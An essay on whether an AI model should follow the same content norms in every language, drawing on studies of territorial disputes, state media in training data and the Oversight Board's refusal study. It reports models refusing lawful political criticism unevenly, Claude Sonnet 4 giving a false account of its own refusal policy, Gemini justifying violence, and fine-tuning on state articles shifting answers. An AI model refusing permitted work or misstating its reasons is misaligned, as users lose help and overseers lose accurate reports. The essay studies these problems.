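# Should a single AI model apply different content norms in different languages?

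## What the question means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, answer people in dozens of languages, and the language of a question can change the substance of the answer. In *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) asked several models about 251 disputed territories, each time in the languages of the countries that claim them. In the paper's opening example, a model has to choose whether Ceuta, a city on the North African coast that Spain governs and Morocco claims, is a territory of Spain or of Morocco. It picks Spain in Spanish and English, and Morocco in Arabic. The multiple-choice format forced the model to name one country. A chatbot writing a whole paragraph can describe both claims, but what it includes can still depend on the language.

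One possible policy is a universal standard, which applies the same content norms in every language. A content norm is a rule, written or learned, about what a model may say, how it weighs views, which sources it relies on, what it refuses and what tone it takes. Under a universal standard, the Spanish and Arabic answers would have the same substance, perhaps that Spain governs Ceuta and Morocco claims it. But the policy alone doesn't determine which answer to give, because answering "Spain" in both languages or "Morocco" in both would also satisfy it.

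Researchers call this sameness cross-lingual consistency, and a model can be consistent while answering badly in every language. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models in Chinese and English, and passed only answers that acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government. Ko is a member of Taiwan's legislature, and Beijing would score the test differently. Qwen3 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was perfectly consistent because it failed all ten questions in both languages.

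Under a second policy, the model follows community-specific norms, which hold for one group of people and may differ from another group's. It would tell a Spanish reader that Ceuta is an autonomous city of Spain, and a Moroccan reader that Ceuta, called Sebta in Arabic, is a Moroccan city under Spanish occupation. Adaptation means changing an answer, in substance or only in delivery, to suit the community it addresses.

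The compromise is to set a minimum group of norms that apply in every language and let the rest vary. Answers about Ceuta, for example, might have to state in every language that Spain administers the city and that Morocco claims it. An Arabic answer could still call the city Sebta, begin with the Moroccan claim and spend longer on colonial history. People who agree on this policy can disagree sharply about which norms belong in the minimum.

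### Five kinds of content norm

Much of that disagreement comes from treating content norms as one thing. There are at least five kinds, and people care about each for different reasons.

The plainest difference between languages is in the facts an answer states. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested products including ChatGPT, Grok, Claude and Copilot on false claims that favor Beijing. The products repeated the claims in 33% of Mandarin answers and 24% of English ones, according to Linkiesta's *Quando i chatbot parlano cinese, la propaganda passa più facilmente* (2026). That gap would be hard to defend as respect for local custom.

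Two answers can both be free of falsehoods and still give different weight to rival views. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) describes Russian media as emphasizing who actually controls territory in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and Ukrainian media as emphasizing who holds it under international law. An accurate answer about Crimea could lead with either. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, includes a rule for such cases, which is to give each significant view attention in proportion to its acceptance and its evidence. Those proportions would differ depending on whether acceptance is counted among Russian speakers or among the world's governments.

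Norms about sources determine which sources an answer relies on. Reporters Without Borders, the press-freedom group, found chatbots passing on material from sanctioned Russian state outlets, according to Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026). Source norms also affect the other kinds of content norms. When Li and colleagues had models consult a country's state media before answering questions about disputed land, the answers moved toward that country's claims.

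A model can also refuse, openly declining to do what someone asked. Hindustan Times' *Chinese censorship is leaking into answers from American AI* (2026) recounts a test in which an Anthropic model would not make a flier criticizing the Chinese leader Xi Jinping and cited safety concerns. Refusal counts are a poor measure of other differences between answers, though they are easy to collect. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found framing that matched the Chinese state's position in about 16% of responses to Chinese prompts and 6% of responses to English ones. The refusal rate was slightly lower in Chinese (3.4%) than in English (4.9%), so counting only refusals would have made the models seem a little more forthcoming in Chinese.

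The last kind covers tone and names. OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives an example about the jirga, a council of elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The assistant may explain what a jirga does and mention the criticism that some rulings conflict with human rights standards, but it should not add that modern courts should probably replace the jirga. Some names contain a claim. The international standard for country codes lists "Taiwan, Province of China", and Ko points out that airline and hotel websites repeat the phrase because their software follows the standard. Someone who thinks names may vary freely has to decide whether this one is a name or an assertion.

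A person may accept one of these kinds of variation and reject another. A Moroccan reader could insist on the name "Sebta" for Ceuta and still not want a chatbot to hide who polices the border. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch similarly think adaptation may be desirable for cultural norms but less so for territory, because people can agree that other cultures do things differently, whereas two claims to the same land exclude each other. That seems right about who owns Ceuta. It is a weaker objection to varying the city's name or the order of the two claims, since neither change makes the answers contradict each other.

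### Language, community and jurisdiction

The question is usually put in terms of languages, but most reasons for varying an answer concern either a community (a group of people with shared norms) or a jurisdiction (the territory whose law applies). Sometimes language, community and jurisdiction coincide. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) includes the dispute between Greece and Türkiye over islands in the Aegean, where the researchers could put each question in Greek for one side and in Turkish for the other. For the Qatar blockade, which began in 2017 when Saudi Arabia and several other Arab states cut ties with Qatar, they had only one language to translate into because both sides speak Arabic. A model that varied its answers by language alone could not answer Qataris and Saudis differently, even if its developer wanted it to.

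People who share a language and a legal system can also belong to communities with different norms. For example, many nationalists in Northern Ireland call its second city Derry, while many unionists call it Londonderry.

Jurisdiction must be considered separately from the other two whenever the right answer depends on where a person is. An English speaker who asks which number to call for an ambulance needs a different answer in Chicago than in London. *Location Not Found* (2026) tests models on questions of this kind. Wording can easily reveal a location, so its instructions tell translators to use the general Hebrew word for "parliament". The more natural choice, "Knesset", would turn a question about any country into one about Israel.

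Product plans tend to bundle language, culture and law. OpenAI is reportedly working with the Abu Dhabi company G42 on a ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates that would suit the local dialect, culture and law, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026). But most people who live in the Emirates are foreign nationals. A nurse from Kerala who works in Dubai, for example, lives under Emirati law but probably writes to a chatbot in Malayalam or English and may share few local cultural norms.

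Researchers who use language as a proxy for country therefore have to choose languages spoken mainly in one country. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, limited their international comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. Spanish and Arabic, the two languages of the Ceuta dispute, do not meet that threshold in any country.

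### How norms enter a model

Developers write down only some of the norms a model follows, and many others come from the training text. A developer first trains a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and the model learns the claims in that text along with its grammar. The sources of the text vary greatly between languages. Li and colleagues found that state media account for 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in one large public collection of training text, and that governments control the outlets behind more than half of those state media pages. In Scottish Gaelic the state media share is 6.4%, all of it from editorially independent broadcasters.

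In the next stage, human feedback, people compare answers and the developer trains the model toward the ones they prefer, so the model also picks up the raters' norms. This later training in one language does not necessarily undo what a model learned in another. Waight and colleagues gave a small open model extra training on only 6,400 news articles scripted by the Chinese state, then put it through standard later-stage training in English. When asked in Chinese about China's government, it gave a more favorable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time.

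Some developers also publish a written specification and train their models toward it, but the models never match it exactly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) concedes that training sometimes accidentally teaches the wrong behavior and cannot cover every situation that users create. A model may therefore follow a rule reliably in one language and less reliably in another, even if nobody who wrote the rule was thinking about languages.

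The company that deploys a model can add its own instructions, which users often can't see. Such a company may override OpenAI's rule about balance. The *Model Spec* gives the example of a business that tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and it would be technically possible for a business to do this in only one language.

Finally, filters outside the model can block a question or an answer. When Ko asked Qwen3 Max "Is Taiwan a country?", he received an error code with no explanation, which he attributes to a filter on the server. If Ko is right, the model itself did not refuse the question, and retraining it would not fix the problem.

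All of this can happen within a single model. Its weights, the numbers set during training, are the same whether a question is in Spanish or Arabic, but the input differs. The model calculates how probable each next word is given the text so far. An Arabic question about Ceuta resembles different training text from a Spanish one, and that text contains different claims.

Models carry knowledge across languages, but imperfectly. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) describes recalling a fact as a two-step process in which the model maps the question into a conceptual space shared by its languages, then turns the result into words in the language of the answer. If the Arabic name for Ceuta lands far from the Spanish one in that space, the model may be unable to recall facts it learned under one name when it is asked about the other.

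Answers can also differ by chance. Chatbots usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same question can get two different answers in the same language. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) finds that this happens significantly more in languages with less training text. A difference between one Spanish answer and one Arabic answer is therefore too little evidence that a model applies different norms in the two languages.

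### Variation somebody chose and variation nobody chose

Some differences between languages or countries come from localization, a developer's deliberate adjustment of a model or product for one country or community. For example, OpenAI is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) sets a rule that the company can be asked to defend: localization may change language or tone but not the balance of facts.

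Other differences seem unintended. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all 11 models tested, from both Chinese and American companies, were more favorable to China in Mandarin. That the pattern follows the language regardless of the developer suggests that it comes from the training text, though the researchers report an association and not a proven cause. Waight and colleagues likewise believe that the influence of state media on models has so far been unintentional. Governments chose what their newspapers printed, but there is no evidence that anyone at the American companies chose to let it influence a chatbot's answers.

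A model's answers alone may not show whether anyone chose to make them differ by language. DeepSeek Chat, a Chinese model, passed five of Ko's ten questions in Chinese and one in English. Ko suspects that the model was deliberately tuned to carry Beijing's message abroad, but admits this is speculation. The suspicion is based on a difference of four questions, and the 11-model study found the opposite tendency in Chinese-built models.

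The distinction matters because the case for community norms supports only variation that reflects those norms, and accidental variation may not. Six governments dispute the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since retired from ChatGPT, assigned them to China when asked in Chinese and to Vietnam when asked in Vietnamese, English, Malay or Tagalog. The Philippines, where Tagalog is spoken, has its own claim, so a defender of local norms has no more reason to want the Tagalog answer than a defender of one standard does.

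Once a developer has measured an unchosen difference between languages and has tools that might reduce it, leaving it alone is a decision, though a less deliberate one than writing a rule. Further training may be one such tool. In *PolyFact*, von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of training meant to make factual answers agree across 12 languages. Some improved consistency, although no method was best on every measure.

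Wikipedia is a useful comparison because its volunteers openly choose much of the variation between its language editions. It has more than 300 of these editions, each a separate encyclopedia run by volunteers. They are divided by language rather than by country, so Spaniards and Mexicans share one edition, just as they share a chatbot's Spanish. Each edition's volunteers write their own rules, including those on neutrality and sources, and people have been arguing over the results for more than twenty years.

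## The case for one standard in every language

The argument for a single standard is very strong on plain matters of fact. Whether Spain governs Ceuta, for example, doesn't depend on the language of the question. If a model gives contradictory answers in Spanish and Arabic, at least one group of readers is being told something false, and an observer can tell this without knowing which answer is right.

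Many apparent contradictions depend on the meaning of a word. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes an example from Waight and colleagues, who asked ChatGPT in English and in Chinese whether China is a democracy. In English, it replied that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese, that the answer depends on how you define "democracy". Both replies are defensible. China's government calls its system a democracy and uses the word for something that doesn't require competing parties, so a Chinese reader may well have that meaning in mind. But this seems a reason to explain both meanings to everyone. An English reader would learn how Beijing uses the word, and a Chinese reader would learn that the main academic indices of democracy don't count China as one.

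The argument from truth rules out contradictions between languages, and it counts against omitting a fact in one language if that fact would change a reader's mind. It doesn't require identical wording, and it doesn't settle which of two views should come first or whether a model should write a rude limerick about a president.

Training a model only for consistency can make its answers worse. If the model has a fact right in English and wrong in Chinese, this training could spread the error to English. More people would then be misinformed, and the mismatch that might have alerted somebody would be gone.

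A universal standard is also fairer to readers. People don't choose their first language, and someone who speaks only one can't check the model's answers in another. An engineer in Taipei who reads English can check a Chinese answer by asking again in English, but an exile in Istanbul who reads only Uyghur has to rely on the Uyghur answer. If the model can give an English speaker a full account of a massacre, its developer needs a very good reason to let it give a Uyghur speaker a less complete one. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011), which interprets the main treaty on free expression, lists linguistic minorities among the people whose right to a wide range of information governments should protect.

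Equal access can't justify giving some readers less information so that everyone gets the same amount. A developer could make accounts of the Tiananmen crackdown in two languages match by cutting the fuller one, but readers of both would then be badly informed. The argument also doesn't require the same text in every language. A Khmer reader may need a paragraph on how the American Electoral College works that a reader in Ohio can skip.

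### Answers that travel, and answers that can be checked

Truth and fairness both concern the person who asked, but answers get passed on. A Moroccan student in Brussels might ask about Ceuta in Arabic, translate the answer into French and put it in an essay. The teacher could not tell that the model had chosen its facts with Moroccan readers in mind. Foreign readers of a Moroccan newspaper can see its name and allow for its point of view, but a pasted paragraph has no such label. Anyone who defends local answers therefore also has to defend their effect on people outside the community.

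How much this matters depends on what varies. The name "Sebta" does little harm in a French essay, and a translator may well change it back to "Ceuta". An omission is worse, because a later reader can't tell that anything is missing.

One standard is also easier to check. An auditor can put the same question to a model in twelve languages and ask the developer to explain every substantive difference between the answers. If norms may vary, the auditor has to establish each community's norms before calling a difference a fault, and the developer can defend almost any discrepancy as adaptation. Uneven standards also make the model easier to misuse in the least protected languages.

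Still, ease of inspection isn't enough to justify a single standard. Health inspectors would have an easier job if every restaurant served the same dish, but that isn't a good reason to require it. The auditing argument better supports requiring developers to write down whatever local norms they adopt, so that outsiders can test for them.

### The human-rights version

None of this determines what the one standard should contain. Evidence can settle matters of fact, but not whether a model should mock a king. A developer could apply its own values worldwide, or those of the country where it is based. Some advocates of a universal standard think either choice would be arbitrary, and want developers to use international human rights law instead.

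Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, protects the right to hold opinions without interference. It also protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds ...", as quoted in the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Freedom of information, opinion and expression* (2013). The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, reads that freedom as covering even deeply offensive expression. Governments may restrict expression only if the restriction passes every part of a strict test.

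Legality requires an accessible law that is precise enough for people to know what they may not say and doesn't leave officials free to ban whatever they like. Religious or customary law doesn't count. The restriction must also serve one of the legitimate aims on the treaty's closed list: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and public morals. A government that appeals to public morals can't rely on the principles of a single tradition. Lastly, the restriction must be necessary and proportionate, so the government must show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat, and choose the least intrusive measure that would work.

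A Canadian dispute shows how demanding the necessity test is. To protect French, Quebec had banned outdoor commercial signs in any other language. The Committee found the ban unnecessary because Quebec could have protected French while leaving English speakers free to advertise in English, for example by requiring signs in both languages.

The same reasoning can guide a developer, with some adjustment. Suppose a company is deciding whether its model should refuse to write a flyer criticizing the king of Thailand, where insulting the monarch can bring up to 15 years in prison. Legality would require the company to publish the rule so that users know about it. The aim might be to protect the user from arrest, though a person's own safety is not obviously on the treaty's list of legitimate aims. The refusal most clearly fails the necessity test, because the model could write the flyer and warn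 the user about Thai law, which is far less intrusive. The Committee also holds that heads of state are legitimately subject to criticism, and it has expressed concern about laws like Thailand's.

David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, brought this approach to technology companies in a report on social media. He wrote that companies should treat human rights law as the authoritative global standard, not "the varying laws of States or their own private interests" (quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report of the Special Rapporteur*). Kaye (2018) also argued that human rights law helps companies resist authoritarian demands. A company that refuses a request from the Thai government can point out that Thailand has accepted the Covenant, whereas citing its terms of service would set one firm's preferences against a country's law. Governments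 also can't defend a restriction just by claiming to know local conditions best. The European Court of Human Rights gives states some leeway on that ground, known as a margin of appreciation, but the Committee refuses to do so when it judges restrictions on expression.

*New U.N. Report on Online Hate Speech* (Douek, 2019) describes the idea as fairly far from the mainstream before Kaye's report and much less so a year later. An article in Lawfare noted that it would still be a significant change for most companies.

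The treaty binds only the states that have joined it, though its supporters sometimes imply a wider reach. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *UN Human Rights Committee* (2011) describes the Committee's interpretation as binding on more than 165 countries, but the binding document is the treaty itself. China has signed it without ratifying it, and Saudi Arabia has done neither, so a company can't tell either government that it is only holding them to what they agreed to.

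Another objection is that Article 19 binds governments, not the companies that make chatbots. A writer in the libertarian magazine Reason, replying to complaints that chatbots are unfair to Donald Trump, argues that private companies have no obligation to treat political messages neutrally. Supporters of the human-rights approach cite the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which say companies have a responsibility to respect human rights and should look for ways to honor them when local law conflicts, but this responsibility is weaker than a legal duty. A person whose model refuses to write a flyer can also write it without help or try another model, so a refusal does much less damage than a censor who can jail people. The human-rights argument is stronger when a handful of models power most of the tools people use to write. A more basic objection is that a universal standard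 is just one community's standard applied more widely.

### The Oversight Board's test

In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026), the Oversight Board tried to hold models to this standard. The Board is a group of outside experts that Meta created to rule on difficult content decisions on its platforms. In March 2026 its researchers sent seven requests, all in English, to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

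Two of the requests were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three were for yes-or-no opinions, such as whether the user should support a government. The other two were for a justification of violence against an authority and a limerick depicting or endorsing such violence. The researchers made each request five times about each of four leaders or institutions in ten jurisdictions and got 13,524 usable responses. Five of the jurisdictions (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US) either have no such laws or show little sign of enforcing them.

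On average, the models refused 34% of requests for flyers and limericks about the restrictive jurisdictions and 14% of those about the permissive ones. The models differed widely, as the Board's figures for eight of them show.

| Model | Refusals, permissive jurisdictions | Refusals, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
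| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 Fast both treated the two groups of countries almost alike, but GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter of requests everywhere and Grok refused none. Both would pass a test of consistency alone. Someone who cares about Article 19 would also ask why GPT-5.2 refused so much lawful criticism. Never refusing doesn't prove that a model's standard is good either. Gemini 3 Flash never refused a flyer or a limerick, but when the researchers asked it to justify violence, it did so 46% of the time, more than any other model.

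The flyers show how misleading a model's own explanations can be. Claude Sonnet 4 (the Board's shorthand for version 4.5) refused four out of five requests for a flyer criticizing President Erdogan of Turkey. In one refusal it wrote that its policy "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", yet it made the flyer every time for Donald Trump and King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused to criticize the Thai king and cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which didn't apply to the researchers' Australian connection. The Oversight Board warns against treating such statements as evidence of why a model refused. They do support the argument from auditing, since comparing leaders was enough to show that the supposed universal policy didn't exist.

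Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern. It has strong protections for speech, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive jurisdictions. Taiwanese law can't explain the difference. The model may have learned to treat anything Beijing contests as sensitive, though this can't be confirmed from the study.

The models refused 41% of requests for opinions about each group of jurisdictions. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments and to advise against protesting restrictive ones. Of the 232 responses that found no good reason to protest against restrictive authorities, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the 145 such responses about permissive ones. But the question was whether there were good reasons to join a protest, and the danger of arrest doesn't show that the protesters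 lack a good cause. A few models that answered more often also account for much of the difference. Both DeepSeek models, for instance, always advised against protesting Chinese authorities.

The study supports the argument about spread better than it supports any claim about the user's language. The Oversight Board asked every question in English so that a model's weaker command of some languages wouldn't distort the comparison, which means the study can't show whether a Thai or Arabic speaker would meet more refusals. It does show that an English-speaking user can run into limits that match the laws of a country they may never have visited. Social media companies can contain this kind of restriction by hiding a post only in the country whose law forbids it. A tendency that a model picked up in training isn't limited by country, and the Board points out that companies building on the model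 may find it hard to override.

There is reason to be cautious even about this, because the flyer request stated that there was a protest in the country concerned and did not indicate that the user was in Australia. A model could reasonably have treated the request as coming from a demonstrator in Bangkok. The Board suggests that models might be less willing to help people in Brisbane protest against events in China. This is plausible, but its researchers never asked the models about a protest in Brisbane. The limerick request does not have this ambiguity about location, but the models refused limericks less often than flyers.

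The main result also rests on only those two requests and ten hand-picked jurisdictions. The Board estimates that the odds of refusal are more than eight times higher for restrictive jurisdictions, with a plausible range of under three to 27 times. The researchers accessed the models through cloud services with the optional safety filters off, so people using the ordinary apps may see different results, as may people using newer versions.

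The cause is also unknown. State media in the training data, later training and company policy are all possible causes. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, suggests that inadequate care by developers could explain many of the effects without any deliberate censorship.

Published criticism has been fairly mild, and much of it concerns the Board more than its numbers. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* presents the study as part of the Board's effort to gain influence beyond Meta, which funds the Board. It adds that the Board has no formal way to influence the other companies and that outside researchers had raised similar concerns before. An older critique, Douek's (2024) *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, accepts that the Board is meaningfully independent of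 Meta but disputes its claim to legitimacy. The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech* stresses that the pattern is an average, driven by some models and absent in others. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, takes the results seriously, particularly the 45% refusal rate for China, but says their cause remains unexplained. According to Tang, the Associated Press asked several AI companies for comment and got no immediate reply.

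The Board's recommendations are more modest than its rhetoric about "censorship-by-proxy" might suggest. It wants developers to disclose how they respond to government requests at every stage from training to deployment, and to publish a policy for demands that conflict with human rights law. When a legal restriction affects an answer, it wants the developer to tell the user what the restriction is and which jurisdiction imposed it. It also wants developers to look for restrictive norms that their models have learned by accident, correct them, and tell business customers how they manage such risks. None of this requires identical answers everywhere. Asking developers to name the jurisdiction would make little sense unless the Board expected them to comply with some local laws, so even these advocates of a global standard seem willing to accept some variation, provided that users can see it.

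### From the principle to particular words

Even if every developer adopted Article 19, they would still have to decide what to do with particular words and images, because a shared principle often doesn't settle that.

In an earlier case, the Board reviewed Meta's removal of a post containing an Iranian protest slogan that literally means "death to Khamenei", the country's supreme leader at the time. The Board overturned the removal because Iranians often use the phrase as political rhetoric, closer to "down with Khamenei". The rule against threats hadn't changed, but the outcome did because the Board took into account how people speak Persian. A reviewer working from a literal English translation would probably have got it wrong.

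Even within one language, a word can be an insult or a joke depending on who uses it. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta oversight board wants company to address ‘human rights impact’*, Meta's Oversight Board allowed a drag performer to use a word with anti-LGBT origins because the performer didn't mean it negatively. Paolo Carozza, a Board co-chair, admitted that no rule can capture all the ways people use the same word.

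Images raise the same difficulty. The swastika marks Buddhist temples on many Japanese maps, while Germany bans most public displays of it as a Nazi symbol. A single standard can handle both uses by considering the purpose of a request instead of its language. The model can refuse Nazi propaganda in every language and still give a German user who wants a map of temples in Kyoto the same symbol as a Japanese user.

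This answer works less well when the danger varies from place to place. In another case, the Board agreed with Meta that a post accusing a Pakistani election candidate of blasphemy should come down. Such an accusation can get a person killed in Pakistan, but in Denmark it might only start an argument. The Article 19 test leads to different results in the two countries because necessity and proportionality depend on the actual threat. People who agree about Article 19 can still disagree about how serious that threat is in Lahore during an election campaign, and a policy team in California is not obviously the best group to decide.

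## The case for norms that follow the community

The simplest argument for local norms is that a community's members know how its words will be taken. A Polish speaker can politely offer help with an imperative, such as "Give it here, I'll carry it". Many English speakers would find that rude and would ask a question instead. Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues (2022) explain this difference in *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP*, a survey of research on language software. A developer who wants a model to be polite in both languages has to let it phrase things differently in each.

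Insults are harder to judge than politeness, because a person can understand every word of an insult and still not recognize it as one. Hume's *A Dialogue* (1751) describes a traveler who tries to end a quarrel by repeating what he takes to be one man's kind words about the other. He remembers and understands the words correctly, but they are a deadly insult in that country, and repeating them makes the quarrel permanent. A moderator who knew only the literal meaning of the Iranian slogan about Khamenei would misunderstand it in much the same way.

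Moderating hate speech also requires local knowledge, though perhaps less than one might expect. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) examined 1.76 million online comments in Singapore, written in English, Chinese and Malay, that mentioned one of eleven identity groups. The targets of hateful comments varied by language much more than the moral terms of the attacks did. On a scale from 0 (no association with language) to 1 (perfect association), targets scored 0.25 and moral terms 0.08. So a moderator in Singapore needs to know which groups are attacked in each language, but can probably use nearly the same description of hate in all three. Language models labeled the comments, and the total amount of hate measured varied by model, so the comparison between languages is more trustworthy than any total.

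Who should decide whether a chatbot may use a word is a separate question from what the word means. The case for letting the community decide is that its members live with the results and can argue about the rules in their own newspapers, courts and elections. A voter in Nairobi can help change Kenya's law on hate speech but has no say over a policy team in San Francisco. If one company's model drafts a large share of a country's speeches and school essays, that team will have a good deal of influence over how people there speak and write.

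Communities also have wishes that an outsider may not think of. Hershcovich and colleagues, drawing on the linguist Steven Bird, point out that every language community has its own views on what it wants and doesn't want from technology in its language. Many Aboriginal Australian communities, for example, avoid naming or showing people who have recently died, and Australian broadcasters often warn viewers before doing so. A model could give the same warning, but a developer in another country would probably never add it unless someone from those communities asked.

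The argument from self-government is about public speech, but much of what people ask a chatbot is private. A town council may decide what goes on its notice board, but not what a resident asks a librarian. Self-government is therefore a better reason to follow local norms in a script for local television than in an answer to one person's question about leaving a religion. The argument also requires a community that can make collective decisions. Kenya can do this through its parliament, but no institution represents everyone who writes in Swahili.

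### Whose standard is the universal one?

A developer who rejects local norms still has to apply some other set of norms. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026), which reviews earlier research, concludes that models' content policies reflect social choices more than any objective way to minimize harm. Those choices often reflect American norms. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) describes an earlier study in which models' judgments of hate speech systematically matched those norms, though the study used only English text.

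Models from different countries can lean toward different values. In a paper from *The 2nd Workshop on Cross-Cultural Considerations in NLP* (2024), Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested now-outdated models on 2,953 multiple-choice questions about cultural values. The answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 leaned toward equality, while those from a model by the Chinese company Baichuan favored hierarchy.

A universal standard's origin undermines the common assumption that it is neutral and only local norms are partial, but it doesn't show that the standard is wrong. Edward Jenner tested his smallpox vaccine in an English village, and it worked everywhere. A developer has to defend the content of its norms, and the Article 19 test is easier to defend than a company's own rules because governments from every region negotiated the treaty behind it.

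Developers can also write one rule for everyone and enforce it mainly in English. In *FanarGuard*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar (2025) used English test sets and their Arabic translations to test filters meant to catch harmful answers. On a measure that falls when a filter misses harmful answers or flags harmless ones, MD-Judge scored 0.85 in English and 0.29 in Arabic, and WildGuard scored 0.86 in English and 0.57 in Arabic.

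Staffing can have a similar effect. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) simulated what Twitter's reported moderators could have achieved in 2022 with good software. They could have cut people's exposure to hate substantially in English, French and German, but hardly at all in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese. In practice, Twitter left about 80% of hateful tweets up for at least five months, with no detectable difference between languages. These are good reasons to spend more on Arabic moderation, but not to give Arabic speakers different norms.

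### What a culture adds to an answer

Following local norms can also make answers more useful. Hershcovich and colleagues divide the cultural differences that matter for language software into four kinds. Their categories help show which adaptations are easy to defend.

Linguistic form and style covers how people say things, such as how they use the imperative in Polish. Common ground is the knowledge and concepts that people in a culture can take for granted. Someone who asks in Danish how to open a bank account probably knows what a CPR number (Denmark's personal identity number) is, while a newcomer asking in English may need an explanation. Hershcovich and colleagues call the topics that people care about "aboutness". Researchers often test software on beer reviews, which mean little in places where nobody drinks beer. A chatbot could make a similar mistake by asking an Indian couple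 about bridesmaids without mentioning the ceremonies that come before the wedding day.

The fourth kind is objectives and values, or what people consider good and worth pursuing. Adapting a model's style, background explanations or choice of topics rarely requires it to take a side, but adapting its values often does. Hershcovich and colleagues want software to respect a culture's values and also to reduce the harm some of those values do to people within the culture. They call this an "impossible position" and admit they have no simple solution. They advise working with members of the culture, who can best judge which parts of it are appropriate to challenge.

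One question can involve several of these differences. Fatehkia and colleagues describe someone asking whether it is OK to eat frog meat. A model might reply that frog is generally safe and that some people consider it a delicacy. This is accurate, but many Muslims who ask will want to know whether Islam allows it. Most schools of Islamic law forbid frog, but the Maliki school, which predominates in Morocco and much of West Africa, generally permits it.

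When someone asks in Arabic whether they can eat frogs, the answer should probably start with the religious rule. But a Muslim in Birmingham may ask the same question in English, and a Christian in Beirut may ask it in Arabic and only be worried about food poisoning. A model could give everyone both the religious rule and the food safety advice, and change only the order. That would serve all these people fairly well, and the model could do it without endorsing or rejecting the religious rule.

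### Three claims about moral difference

People who defend local norms often say that morality differs from place to place, and they can mean three quite different things.

People who argue for norms that follow the community may only be describing how societies differ. Descriptive moral relativism is the claim that societies have deep and widespread moral disagreements, which matter more than whatever they agree on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004, last revised in June 2026) treats this claim as controversial. Rules against lying, stealing and killing are very common, and some apparent moral disagreements are really about facts or religious doctrine. Even if the claim is true, we can't infer from it what a model should say. Societies disagreed deeply about slavery in 1800, and that didn't make slavery right in any of them.

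A second possible meaning is that no moral norm is correct for everyone, a view philosophers call metaethical relativism. On this view, the truth or justification of a moral judgment depends on the traditions, convictions or practices of some group, so "polygamy is wrong" could be true in one society and false in another. In 1947, while the United Nations was debating human rights, the American Anthropological Association took a similar position, declaring that moral values are relative to cultures and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's.

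The remaining claim is that a single principle can lead to different verdicts in different circumstances. If polygamy has good consequences in one society and bad ones in another, someone who judges practices by their consequences could call it right in the first and wrong in the second, and mean both judgments to be true for everyone. Hume compares such cases to the Rhine and the Rhone, which rise in the same mountains and flow in opposite directions because of the same gravity. His hardest example is the Athenian parent who left a newborn to die and said he did it out of love, because he thought a life of poverty worse than death. Hume didn't think all such reasoning was sound, but he thought people who share principles can correct each other's mistakes.

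Only the second of these claims is relativism about what is right, and the practical case for local norms mostly doesn't depend on it. A model can use a Polish imperative because it should be polite to everyone. It can be stricter about blasphemy accusations in Pakistan than in Denmark because it should never help to get people killed. The argument from self-government isn't relativist either, because "every community has a right to govern its public speech" is a universal moral claim. Relativism wouldn't guarantee tolerance, because if moral truth varies between societies, "people ought to be tolerant" may be false in some of them.

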